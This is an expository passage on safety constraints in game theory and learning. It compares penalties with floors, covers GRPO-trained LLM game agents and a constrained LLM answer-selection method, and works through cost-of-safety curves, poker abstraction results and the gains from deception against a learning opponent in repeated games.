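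The zeros are also weaker evidence than usual, because exploitability here is an average over a fixed pool of opponents instead of the worst case over all opponents. In Kuhn poker the pool contains two players, one that always bets and one that plays close to equilibrium. Playing against an equilibrium opponent exposes few mistakes, because many bad strategies do as well against it as good ones. In the running example, always playing row 1 earns the full 0.2 against an equilibrium opponent and would look perfectly safe, although its true exploitability is 1.2. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that they measure an advantage within the pool, but they also write that the models converged to the equilibrium strategy against it. Kuhn poker is small enough to compute the exact worst case, which would have tested that claim.

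Under a penalty, unlike a floor, a higher payoff can make up for higher exploitability. In the version of negotiation with several items to divide, SEPO raised Gemma's payoff from 6.04 to 10.93, and its measured exploitability rose from 0.06 to 0.14. The combined safety score still improved from −0.32 to +2.19, because the extra payoff outweighed the extra penalty. Across the ten combinations of game and model, exploitability fell below the untrained model's level in five, rose above it in four and stayed the same in one. These counts use Qwen's step-75 result for Kuhn poker.

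The prisoner's dilemma figures are hard to use because the text and the table conflict for Gemma, even on whether the expert games helped. The text reports an exploitability of 0.625 at every stage and a safety score that the expert games improved from −0.297 to −0.048. The table gives exploitabilities of 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703, and a safety score that the expert games lowered from +0.761 to +0.455. For Qwen, the text and the table agree that exploitability fell from 5.000 to 3.125 and then to 1.250.

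### Why a shared penalty has no effect

SEPO uses a standard training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model plays the same game several times, and each play is called a rollout. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the moves from above-average rollouts more likely.

If every rollout has the same penalty P, the penalty cancels:

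(uᵣ − P) − (ū − P) = uᵣ − ū,

where uᵣ is the payoff of rollout r and ū is the group's average payoff. Two rollouts with payoffs of 2 and 1 end up half a point above and below their average whether P is 0 or 100. The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model.

Arumugam and colleagues point this out and say they avoid it by measuring exploitability separately for each rollout, against freshly sampled opponents. However, their printed algorithm calculates one P for each training opponent and subtracts it from all the rollouts. The algorithm compares rollouts round by round instead of over whole games, which they say prevents the cancellation, but a P shared by every rollout in a round still cancels within that round. If their code follows the printed algorithm, the penalties had no effect on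 training.

Their ablation doesn't rule this out. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability stayed at 0.33 ± 0.02 with whole-game comparison and reached 0.312 ± 0.011 with round-by-round comparison. The difference is within the stated margins. The ablation also tests the method of comparison, so even a larger difference would not isolate the effect of the penalty.

Penalties that vary between rollouts can still cause problems, depending on how the trainer normalises them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the trainer adds up the weighted terms before normalising, changing one weight changes the common divisor and so rescales every other term. They instead normalise each term separately before applying the weights. This made learning more stable in a grid world with limits of 1 percent on stepping into lava and on letting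 the battery run low.

But separate normalisation changes what a weight means. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no violation is 0.5 if violations occur half the time and about 0.1 if they occur 1 percent of the time, so the same weight penalises each violation about five times as heavily in the second case. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. This matters less for them than for someone choosing a fixed penalty weight, because they specify acceptable violation rates and let the weights adjust, much as Constrained CFR updates its multipliers.

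### The Safety Game

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, start with a hard limit and then soften it. A language model has several candidate answers to a question, one of which is a safe but useless fallback, such as a refusal. Mᵢ is how much more helpful answer i is than the fallback, and Δᵢ is how much riskier it is. The system chooses probabilities πᵢ for the answers by solving a small linear program:

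maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T.

This is an own-strategy limit, since the risk scores don't depend on the user's behaviour. The system asks a frozen model whether each candidate answer is helpful and whether it is harmful, and scores each question by the logarithm of the probability of "yes". On that scale, the cap of T = 1 used in the main tests allows an answer's estimated probability of being harmful to be up to about 2.7 times the fallback's. The method is appealing because it needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals beyond the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

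The best mixture usually lies exactly on the cap, where a tiny change in the scores can alter which mixture is chosen. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh therefore replace the cap with a smooth S-shaped penalty that begins just below T and levels off above it. They accept that the system may then exceed the cap when the extra helpfulness outweighs the penalty.

The final step weakens the guarantee further, because the system always gives the most probable answer instead of drawing one from the mixture. Suppose a cautious answer has M = 1 and Δ = 0.5, a full answer has M = 3 and Δ = 2, and the cap is 1.5. The linear program assigns probability 2/3 to the full answer and 1/3 to the cautious one, for an average risk of exactly 1.5. The system then gives the full answer every time, with a risk of 2.

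Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the method with six other ways of choosing among the same answers, using five models and three benchmarks. It came first or tied for first in 11 of the 15 combinations. The clearest gains were on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions. With Llama-2-7B, it chose the right answer 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.7 percent for the best alternative. But it did worse than the best alternative with the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scoring 39.0 percent against 44.6. These figures measure how often the system chose the benchmark's preferred answer, not how often it stayed within the cap.

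Softening the cap didn't improve accuracy in the paper's comparison on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. With the 1B model, the version with a linear penalty above the cap scored 51.4 percent and the smooth version scored 43.7 percent. With an 8B model, the scores were 50.4 and 50.0 percent. The linear version used the fallback for 38 percent of questions with the smaller model, while the smooth version never used it.

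Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also interpret their penalty as a chance event. With probability 1/(β + 1) only helpfulness counts, and with probability β/(β + 1) the answer faces a safety check, where β is the largest permitted penalty weight. Any penalty weight on harm is mathematically close to a belief about how often harm will be what matters. For example, maximising the main payoff plus three times the side payoff is the same as maximising the expected payoff when the main payoff counts with probability 1/4 and the side payoff with probability 3/4.

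### Opponents who are hostile some of the time

Sam Ganzfried makes such a belief part of the equilibrium in *Safe Equilibrium* (2022). Nash equilibrium assumes that opponents are always rational, and a maximin strategy, which has the best worst case, assumes that they always try to do as much damage as possible. Ganzfried assumes that an opponent is rational with probability 1 − ε and may do anything otherwise. If u(x, y) is a player's payoff, the player's strategy x* in an ε-safe equilibrium maximises

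(1 − ε) · u(x, y*) + ε · min over y of u(x, y),

where y* is the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The opponent's strategy satisfies the same condition for its own payoff, possibly with a different ε. At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at ε = 1 each player simply plays a maximin strategy. The ε here is a probability, unlike the ε of McCracken and Bowling's ε-safe strategies, which is an amount of payoff.

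Suppose a car approaches a family at the roadside:

| Car's choice | Payoff if the family waits | Payoff if the family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed | 2 | −50 |
| Slow down | 1 | −10 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

If a rational family would wait, keeping speed is worth 2 − 52ε and slowing down is worth 1 − 11ε. The car should keep its speed if ε is below 2.4 percent, stop if ε is above 9.1 percent, and slow down in between. Most drivers would slow down, but that is neither the best reply to a waiting family nor the choice with the best worst case.

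Ganzfried proves that an ε-safe equilibrium exists in every strategic-form game (a game written as a table of payoffs), for any values of ε. This follows from the fixed-point argument for coupled floors, which doesn't need Slater's condition here because the set of permitted strategies is fixed. The objective is a linear function of x plus a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave and the best replies form a convex set.

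Computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. When ε = 0, the problem is the same as finding a Nash equilibrium. For other values below 1, we can give each player an extra move that is terrible for whoever uses it and causes the other player the same large loss whatever they do. A hostile player always uses this move, so the worst case is the same for all the original strategies. A rational player never uses it, so the remaining problem is to find a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Ganzfried gives exact algorithms for two or more players and faster approximate ones.

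For the main payoff of a zero-sum game, the concept adds nothing. An ordinary equilibrium strategy already maximises both terms, so it is ε-safe for every ε. In the running example the answer stays at p = 0.4. The idea becomes useful if the designer applies it to the side payoff and requires

(1 − ε) · xᵀBy* + ε · min over y of xᵀBy ≥ θ.

At the unrestricted equilibrium, the left-hand side is 0.66 − 0.06ε, so the player meets a floor of 0.65 as long as ε is at most 1/6. In the variant where a rational opponent always plays column 1, the left-hand side is 1 − 0.5ε if the player always chooses row 2, which meets the floor as long as ε is at most 0.7. The requirement lies between the coupled floor (ε = 0) and the worst-case floor (ε = 1).

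Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, limit how far opponents stray from equilibrium instead of how often they turn hostile. Each player prepares for the worst strategy within a certain distance of what the others play in equilibrium. This distance is the amount of probability that must be moved between actions, weighted by how far apart the designer sets those actions. At a distance of zero the result is a Nash equilibrium, and at a large enough distance it is a maximin strategy. If any two columns are set 1 apart, the unrestricted equilibrium in the running example keeps the side payoff at 0.65 or more up to a distance of 0.1, at which the opponent plays column 1 half the time.

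These equilibria exist under the same conditions as Nash equilibria, and finding one in a finite game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. In Lanzetti and colleagues' experiments, which included traffic congestion and competition between firms, the extra caution often raised every player's payoff. That is an advantage over maximin play, which in their version of the car example leaves the car stopped and the family waiting. But neither kind of equilibrium guarantees anything against an opponent who goes beyond the assumed probability or distance.

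### When a softer rule is enough

A sufficiently high price can guarantee a floor, though only with a separate calculation. Let v be the value of the unrestricted game, θ_max the highest worst-case side payoff that any strategy can guarantee, and m the main payoff guaranteed by a strategy that achieves it. Then for any floor θ below θ_max, every weight

λ ≥ (v − m)/(θ_max − θ)

produces a strategy that meets θ, because the player can't gain more than v − m by giving up safety. In the running example this is 0.2/(0.667 − 0.65) = 12, although any weight above 3 would do. The player then gets a guaranteed main payoff of 0 instead of the 0.05 available under the floor. A designer who can calculate v, m and θ_max could have solved the problem with the floor directly, so this is mostly useful for checking a price that someone has already chosen.

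Without such a calculation, a penalty allows any amount of harm as long as the player's gain outweighs the penalty. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, accept fixed penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, which seems right. Fixed penalties also suit harms that have a real price, if whoever suffers them is compensated. If a law or contract specifies a level, a penalty is the wrong tool, because nobody can tell from its weight whether the player will comply.

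Assigning a probability to hostility is reasonable when the player meets many opponents and can estimate how many are hostile. Even then, the floor holds only on average across opponents. With ε = 1/6 in the running example, the side payoff averages 0.65 but is 0.60 in every encounter with a hostile opponent. If a different person bears the harm each time, the people affected by the hostile encounters do not benefit from the higher payoffs in the others.

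The estimate also has to stay valid after the opponents learn about it. The Los Angeles sheriff's department could put a price on lost fares and use ticket checks to estimate how many passengers don't pay. But a terrorist who knows that the department plans for one hostile passenger in a million can still choose the day and station of an attack.

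## What safety costs, and what it is measured against

Hamel and Löhne object that guarding against every worst case makes a player too conservative, which suggests that a player gives up a lot of payoff for safety. Wu and colleagues prove that two robots with perfect safety filters can reach an equilibrium in which neither is exploitable, which suggests that safety need not reduce payoff at all. The results are compatible because they assume different opponents. Hamel and Löhne's cautious player faces an opponent who may do anything, while each robot in the theorem faces one who also plays safely. Any estimate of how much payoff a player gives up for safety depends on what it assumes about the opponent.

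### The value of the game as the floor rises

For a strategy x, let g(x) be the main payoff it guarantees and h(x) the side payoff it guarantees:

g(x) = min over y of xᵀAy, h(x) = min over y of xᵀBy.

Under a worst-case floor of θ, the restricted game has the value

V(θ) = max over x of g(x), subject to h(x) ≥ θ.

If v is the value of the unrestricted game, the cost of safety is v − V(θ). In the running example it develops as follows:

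| Floor θ | Best p | V(θ) | Cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Above 2/3 | none | none | none |

A floor θ of up to 0.60 doesn't reduce the main payoff, because the equilibrium strategy already meets it. Between 0.60 and 2/3, the value is 2 − 3θ, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers the main payoff by 0.03. No strategy meets a floor above 2/3.

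In every game with a worst-case floor, the floor does not lower the player's guaranteed value until it exceeds the highest side payoff that any equilibrium strategy can guarantee. Between that point and the highest floor that any strategy can meet, there is usually a range in which the floor lowers the value. In the variant where the opponent always prefers column 1, the value is unchanged up to a floor of 0.50 and then falls as 2 − 2θ. In the variant with a third row, which has a side payoff of 1 in both columns, the floor starts to lower the value at the same point and by the same amount as in the original game, but the highest floor that can be met rises to 1, where the player can guarantee only −1.

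A coupled floor has no such curve, because its equilibria can have different values.

### Why the curve has this shape

V cannot rise with θ, because a higher floor only removes strategies from the safe set.

V is also concave. Let x₁ be a best strategy under the floor θ₁ and x₂ a best strategy under θ₂, and let x mix them with weights t and 1 − t. Against any opponent strategy, each payoff of the mixture is the same weighted average of the payoffs of x₁ and x₂. Therefore

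h(x) ≥ tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂ and g(x) ≥ tV(θ₁) + (1 − t)V(θ₂).

The mixture meets the averaged floor and guarantees at least the averaged value, so V at the averaged floor is at least that high.

To see why the graph of V consists of straight segments, consider all pairs (q, r) for which some strategy guarantees a side payoff of at least q and a main payoff of at least r. The linear program for worst-case floors describes these pairs by linear inequalities in q, r, x and the dual vectors. Projecting onto the (q, r) plane gives a region with finitely many straight edges, and V(θ) is the height of its upper boundary at q = θ. With the nonlinear convex limits that Davis and colleagues allow, V is still concave, but its graph can be curved.

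The slope comes from the Lagrange multiplier. If λ is a multiplier for the floor θ, then

V(θ) = max over x of g(x) + λ(h(x) − θ).

The best strategy under some other floor θ′ is one of the candidates in this maximum. It guarantees a main payoff of V(θ′) and a side payoff of at least θ′, so V(θ) ≥ V(θ′) + λ(θ′ − θ), which rearranges to

V(θ′) ≤ V(θ) − λ(θ′ − θ).

A line of slope −λ therefore touches the curve at θ and never passes below it. In the middle of a straight segment, only the line along that segment does this, so λ is the shadow price. At a corner, many lines do. For example, every λ from 0 to 3 is a multiplier at θ = 0.60, so a solver may report 0 even though raising the floor further lowers the optimal value by 3 per unit. Borwein and Zhu credit the economist David Gale with a rigorous proof that, for well-behaved convex problems, the multipliers correspond exactly to these touching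 lines.

Because V is concave and never rises, a designer can estimate the whole curve from a few solutions. Suppose the designer solves the running example at floors of 0.50 and 0.65 and finds values of 0.20 and 0.05, with V falling at a rate of 3 at the second floor. The value at 0.60 must then be at least 0.10, the height of the straight line between the two points, and at most 0.20, the value at the lower floor. Solving at 0.60 gives exactly 0.20.

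Concavity also means that each further unit of safety requires giving up at least as much payoff as the one before. A small loss at a low floor is therefore weak evidence that the loss will be small at a high one, because the loss per unit may jump at the next corner. Guo's capacity frontier has the same kind of corners, with information on the vertical axis.

### The same strategy against different opponents

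V(θ) assumes that the opponent may use any strategy and tries to minimise the main payoff. Other opponents give other costs. With a floor of 0.65, the restricted player moves from p = 0.4 to p = 0.35:

| Opponent | Main payoff at p = 0.4 | Main payoff at p = 0.35 | Cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all strategies | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Worst case if column 1 appears at most half the time | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
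| Plays its unrestricted equilibrium strategy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always plays column 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The 0.15 in the first row is both the loss of game value and the exploitability of p = 0.35 against unrestricted opponents. The two figures differ when a solver returns a strategy that isn't quite the best safe one, because its exploitability is then the loss of game value plus the solver's error.

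Papers on restricted games often report only the error. The main theorem of Davis and colleagues, for example, bounds a gap that is zero at the restricted equilibrium. A gap of zero means the algorithm has found the best safe strategy, but in the running example that strategy still guarantees 0.15 less than the player could guarantee without the floor.

In the second row the opponent is also restricted, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues. That theorem measures exploitability from the value of the game in which both players are safe. This value can be above or below v, because restricting the maximising player can only lower it and restricting the minimising player can only raise it. For example, if the maximising player must keep p between 0.30 and 0.35 and the opponent may play column 1 at most half the time, the value is 0.175, below the original 0.20. If the opponent's limit is 30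 percent instead, the maximising player does best at p = 0.30 and the value is 0.25. We therefore can't tell from zero exploitability in such a game whether safety lowered the value, raised it or left it unchanged compared with the original game.

Results against a fixed population depend even more on which opponents are in it. Against an opponent who plays its equilibrium strategy, every p gets the same payoff, so no floor appears to lower it. An opponent who always plays column 2 makes safety seem to raise the payoff. The result also depends on the comparison strategy. Against an opponent who always plays column 1, the safe strategy gets 0.15 less than the equilibrium strategy but 1.95 less than the best reply. S2C's exploitability score from the touchdown tournament has the same weakness.

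### Evidence from restricted poker players

The most detailed measurements of how much a player loses when its strategies are restricted come from poker. Researchers there use abstraction, which groups similar hands and requires the player to treat every hand in a group alike. Its purpose is to make the game small enough to solve and is unrelated to safety, but it removes strategies just as a floor on a second payoff does.

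Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, proved that giving a player more strategies never increases its exploitability if the solver leaves the opponent unrestricted. Like the proof that V never rises, their proof uses the fact that a maximum over a larger set is at least as high. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses the theorem to justify abstraction, and *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a version of it for a newer way of grouping hands.

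The theorem fails if the solver restricts the opponent too and the resulting strategy then has to play against unrestricted opponents. Waugh and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the row player's payoffs are

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the solver assumes that the opponent can play only c. If the row player can use only B, it guarantees itself 5 in the full game. If it can also use A, it switches to A to get 8 against c, but its guarantee in the full game drops to 0 because the real opponent can play other moves.

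The effect was large in Leduc Hold'em, the six-card poker game. Waugh and colleagues measured exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

| What the player can tell apart | Opponent assumed by the solver | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Unrestricted | 0 |
| Own card; whether the shared card pairs it | Unrestricted | 55.2 |
| Only whether the shared card pairs its own | Unrestricted | 219.3 |
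| Everything | Knows its own card and whether the shared card pairs it | 491.0 |

A player who could use any strategy and prepared for a limited opponent was more than twice as exploitable as one who ignored its own card until the shared card appeared. Picking an unusually exploitable equilibrium strategy explains little of this difference, since even the free player's least exploitable equilibrium strategy had an exploitability of 482.7.

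The same mistake can make a safety floor appear to improve a player's guarantee. Suppose a designer wrongly assumes that the opponent in the running example plays column 1 at most 30 percent of the time. Without a floor, the solver chooses p = 0, which has an exploitability of 1.2. With a floor of 0.65, it chooses p = 0.30, which has an exploitability of 0.3. A study comparing these two strategies would report that safety reduced exploitability by 0.9, but the floor only limited the damage from the designer's wrong assumption.

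In full-size limit hold'em, Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, sorted hands into 5, 8 or 12 groups per betting round. They computed twelve strategies with different restrictions on the player and the assumed opponent, and played 200 million hands between each pair. Five of the twelve show the pattern, with results in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

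| Player's groups | Assumed opponent | Average result against the others | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 groups | 19.0 | 435.8 |
| 12 | 12 groups | 15.8 | 289.2 |
| 5 | 12 groups | −19.7 | 234.4 |
| 12 | Unrestricted | −11.5 | 87.3 |
| 5 | Unrestricted | −37.6 | 122.4 |

Of the twelve strategies, the one with the best average result was the most exploitable, and the least exploitable one lost to the field on average. Cutting the player from 12 groups to 5 always hurt its average result. This also increased exploitability when the assumed opponent was unrestricted, but reduced it when the assumed opponent had 12 groups.

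Bard and colleagues suggest that a designer who fears injuries or deaths may care only about the worst case, while one who expects ordinary opponents may prefer a good average. That seems right, but the averages come from a set of twelve related strategies, and a different set could change the ranking.

### Why ratios of values mislead

It is tempting to report the cost of safety as a percentage of the original value. In the running example, the floor of 0.65 reduces the value from 0.20 to 0.05, a loss of 75 percent. But adding a constant to every main payoff changes nothing about how either player should play, and it changes the percentage completely:

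| Added to every main payoff | Value without floor | Value with floor | Loss in percent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 75 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 12.5 | 0.15 |
| −0.1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 150 | 0.15 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.15 | undefined | 0.15 |

The difference is the same in every row. It still depends on the units, but a reader who knows what one unit means can judge it. If the units are arbitrary, dividing the difference by the range of the main payoff gives 0.15/3, or 5 percent. A single extreme payoff that no sensible player reaches can inflate that range, so the range needs checking too.

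A percentage loss makes sense when zero has a natural meaning, as with revenue or the loss of 75 percent of all interceptions. The same percentage of an arbitrary score is not meaningful in this way.

### When a restriction pays

In a zero-sum game, restricting one player can never raise the payoff that player can guarantee. In other games the opponent is pursuing its own payoff, and a restriction can change its behaviour in the restricted player's favour. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare:

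| | Opponent swerves | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The player's payoff comes first in each cell. If the opponent swerves with probability q, swerving earns the player 1 + 2q and daring earns 4q. These are equal at q = 1/2. By symmetry, both drivers swerving half the time is an equilibrium. Each gets 2 on average, but they crash in a quarter of games.

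Suppose a rule forbids the player to dare, and the opponent knows it. The opponent then dares, to get 4 instead of 3, and the player gets 1. If the rule instead forbids the player to swerve, the opponent swerves, to get 1 instead of 0, and the player gets 4. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the first rule lowers the player's payoff by 1 and the second raises it by 2.

Both rules prevent crashes in equilibrium, but only the ban on daring prevents them whatever the opponent does. The ban on swerving relies on the opponent to give way, so it meets a coupled floor on the probability of avoiding a crash but not a worst-case floor.

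The gain and the loss both depend on the opponent knowing about the rule. If the opponent doesn't know about it and keeps swerving half the time, the player's expected payoff is 2 with or without the rule. Both also depend on which equilibrium is used as the baseline, because Chicken has two others, in which one driver always dares and the other always swerves. A player who always dares in the baseline equilibrium already gets 4 and gains nothing from a ban on swerving.

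If the safe rule applies to both drivers, so that neither may dare, each gets 3, which is 1 more than in the mixed equilibrium. A driver who accepts the rule alone loses 1. Testing the rule on only one driver would therefore make it look worse than it would be as a general standard.

### The price of honesty

A ban on deception is also a restriction on strategies. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a player could gain by deceiving its opponent. The opponent learns by counting how often the player has used each action. In the main version, the opponent picks the action that would have earned it the most against all the player's past actions. This rule, empirical risk minimisation, works well if the player keeps drawing its actions from one fixed distribution, but a player who knows the rule can manipulate the counts.

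Non-deceptive play, by their definition, means announcing a fixed mixed strategy and following it. The best such strategy takes the opponent's best reply into account. The deception bonus over T rounds is

(total payoff of the best sequence of actions) − T · (payoff per round of the best announced strategy).

In the running example, the best announced strategy is p = 0.4, which earns 1 over five rounds. The learning opponent plays column 1 when row 1 makes up less than 40 percent of past play and column 2 when it makes up more. If it breaks ties in favour of column 1, the player can do the following:

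| Round | Opponent plays | Player plays | Main payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | column 1 | row 1 | 2 |
| 2 | column 2 | row 2 | 1 |
| 3 | column 2 | row 2 | 1 |
| 4 | column 1 | row 1 | 2 |
| 5 | column 2 | row 2 | 1 |

After five rounds, row 1 makes up exactly 40 percent of past play, so the cycle can repeat. The cycle earns 7 instead of 1, or 1.2 more per round. By contrast, honesty does not lower the guaranteed payoff, because in a zero-sum game no strategy guarantees more than the announced equilibrium strategy.

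The floor also appears to lower the player's payoff against this opponent by far more than it lowers the game value. The profitable cycle has an average side payoff of only 0.30. A player who meets the worst-case floor of 0.65 in every round can play row 1 at most 35 percent of the time, so the opponent eventually settles on column 1 and the player averages at most 0.05. This is 1.35 less per round than the cycle yields, a difference nine times the loss of game value.

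Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the bonus can be zero, for example when the opponent has one action that is always best. It can also be arbitrarily large if payoffs are unbounded, and even with bounded payoffs it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Some tricks need many rounds of preparation, and in one of their games, where the player has five actions, the single large prize takes 12,901 rounds to win.

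Finding the best deception is computationally hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff in every game, or come within T^α of it for any fixed α between 0 and 1, where T is the number of rounds. This is true even for zero-sum games. The proof builds a game from a logic puzzle, and each of the player's first moves sets one of the puzzle's variables to true or false. The opponent risks a huge loss only if those moves solve the puzzle, so any method that finds a near-best sequence of moves also solves the puzzle. This construction needs a payoff that is large compared with the number of rounds, and it is not known whether zero-sum games with modest payoffs are equally hard. An exact method works when there are few actions, because the opponent's behaviour depends only on how many times the player has taken each action.

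Ahmadi and colleagues also computed the bonus in random games, using 500 games for each setting and drawing payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1. One series used 25 rounds and varied the number of actions, while the other used three actions and varied the number of rounds. The average bonus was substantial in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions, but it stayed low in games where the two players' payoffs were independent. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

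They suggest that players gain less from deception when they have opportunities to cooperate. This may also be because announcing a strategy can be powerful in itself, as in Chicken. A driver who credibly announces that they will dare gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, so deception can't add anything. In a zero-sum game, an announcement earns only the value of the game.

The bonus probably overstates how much a player loses by being honest, because the benchmark rules out adapting as well as deceiving. In the five-round cycle, the player gives the best reply to a move it can predict, which many people wouldn't call deceptive. A fairer benchmark would let a player announce an adaptive rule and follow it.

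The opponent is also unusually easy to predict. If it used a learning algorithm with average regret below ε, a player in the running example, honest or not, could average at most 0.2 + ε, because for any mixture of rows the player had used, some fixed column would have held the player's average to 0.2 or less.

### What evidence would settle the question

A single figure for the payoff lost to safety could describe any point on the curve. The most useful evidence would be whole curves for realistic games, together with the floors that regulators, operators or customers actually ask for. Safety lowers the main payoff little in practice if those floors mostly fall where the curve is flat, but a lot if they lie close to the highest achievable floor, and a better algorithm can't change that loss. Davis and colleagues solved the transit game under several risk bounds, which is the right kind of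 experiment, but one small patrol game can't show what is typical.

The unrestricted player needs as much computation and tuning as the restricted one. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the payoff lost to the safety restriction with differences in training quality. The players compared with S2C in the touchdown game can't serve as the unrestricted benchmark, because none of them was the best possible unsafe player.

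Both players should then face the same kinds of opponent, including one trained specifically against each. In small enough games, researchers can compute the exact worst case. In larger games, a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is, and a weakly trained opponent gives a poor estimate. If the study also uses a population of opponents, the researchers should fix its members before seeing results.

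For games that are not zero-sum, the experiment also has to vary whether opponents know about the restriction in advance and whether it binds them too. In Chicken, these choices alone change the effect of a ban on daring from a loss of 1 to a gain of 1.

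## Whether the floor survives learning and recomputation

Cost curves compare finished strategies, but a floor is harder to keep while the strategy is still changing. A player may have to learn the payoffs or the opponent's habits from real play, or a program in a large game may recompute part of its strategy after the game has begun. Constrained CFR can break a limit in some rounds of simulated training without doing harm, because only the average strategy is put into use, but in real play a violation in any round matters.

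### Keeping an opponent's payoff between two limits

*Exploiting Opponents under Utility Constraints in Sequential Games* (Bernasconi-de-Luca, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2021) considers a program that plays the same game many times against a person. The program should win, but people give up if they lose too often and get bored if they win too often. So the person's expected payoff, xᵀBy\*, where y\* is the person's strategy, must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is a floor that has to hold only against y\*, but the program doesn't know y\* at the start.

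Their algorithm, COX-UCB, assumes that y\* never changes. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates how likely the person is to make each move. The estimate is the number of times the program has seen the move, divided by the number of rounds and by the average probability that chance and the program's own moves allow play to reach that decision.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate. All strategies that fit the intervals form a region that contains y\* with high probability.
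3. It allows only strategies that keep the person's payoff within the limits for every y in the region. By the duality argument used for worst-case floors, this takes a list of linear inequalities whose length is proportional to the size of the game tree.
4. Among these, it plays the strategy with the highest main payoff against the most favourable y in the region.

The algorithm also has to keep collecting data from all parts of the game. It does this by choosing strategies from the permitted set that give every sequence of its own moves at least a small minimum probability, which shrinks slowly over time. Occasionally playing a random strategy would break the limits.

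In the running example, suppose the opponent picks column 1 with probability 0.4 in every round and the floor is 0.65. With no data, the player must allow for any opponent strategy, so p must lie between 0.30 and 0.35, as under a worst-case floor. Once the player has learned from data that the probability of column 1 is between 0.3 and 0.5, any p up to 0.40 is safe. If the player knows the probability exactly, any p up to 0.50 is safe, as under a coupled floor.

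At 95 percent confidence, the paper's formula requires about 2,600 rounds to estimate the probability to within 0.1, although a standard bound for a single probability would need fewer than 200. If the floor is 0.67, slightly more than any strategy can guarantee in the worst case, the safe set starts out empty and is still empty after 2,600 rounds, but it contains some strategies by about 10,000. Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues note that enough data always make the set nonempty, but until then the program has to play strategies that are not guaranteed to meet the floor.

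They prove that regret grows no faster than √(T ln T) over T rounds. They measure regret against the best strategy in the current safe set, so regret does not include the payoff that the program loses because that set is still small.

In tests against randomly generated strategies in small versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker, the opponents' payoffs stayed within limits of −0.3 and 0.3. The runs lasted hundreds of thousands of rounds in Kuhn and up to 20 million in Leduc, far more than any person would play. People also change how they play. If the opponent in the running example plays column 1 with probability 0.4 until the player settles on p = 0.50, then always plays column 1, the side payoff drops to 0.50.

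### A threshold in every round

COX-UCB is given the payoffs and learns only the opponent's strategy. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) studies a player who knows neither the payoffs nor how the environment behaves, and who sees only a noisy payoff and a noisy cost after each round. The environment can be an opponent with a fixed strategy. A cap on the expected cost is the same as a floor on its negative. A hard threshold requires the player's strategy to respect the cap in every round with high probability, while a soft threshold lets the strategy exceed the cap as long as the total excess grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

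They prove that a hard threshold generally makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the player never catches up with the best safe strategy. For example, suppose the floor is 0.65 and the player knows one strategy with a side payoff of exactly 0.65. An untested strategy has a higher main payoff and a side payoff of either 0.60 or 0.70. The player can find out which only by trying it, but trying it breaks the floor if the side payoff is 0.60. The player must therefore never try it, and if its side payoff is in fact 0.70, the player loses the same amount of main payoff in every round.

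A known strategy whose side payoff exceeds the floor by some slack solves the problem. If its side payoff is 0.70, the floor is 0.65, and side payoffs cannot be negative, the player can use an untested strategy 7 percent of the time without going below the floor, even if the untested strategy has a side payoff of 0. With a slack of 0.01 instead of 0.05, that falls to 1.5 percent. Bernasconi and colleagues show that the achievable regret is of order √T/λ, where λ is the slack, so halving the slack doubles the regret.

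To see where this expression comes from, suppose that after t rounds the player's estimates of the side payoff may be wrong by about 1/√t. The best safe strategy usually lies exactly on the floor, so the player can't yet be sure that this strategy is safe. To cover the possible error, the player has to mix in the known strategy with a weight of roughly 1/(λ√t). The payoff lost in that round is proportional to this weight, and summing over T rounds gives a multiple of √T/λ.

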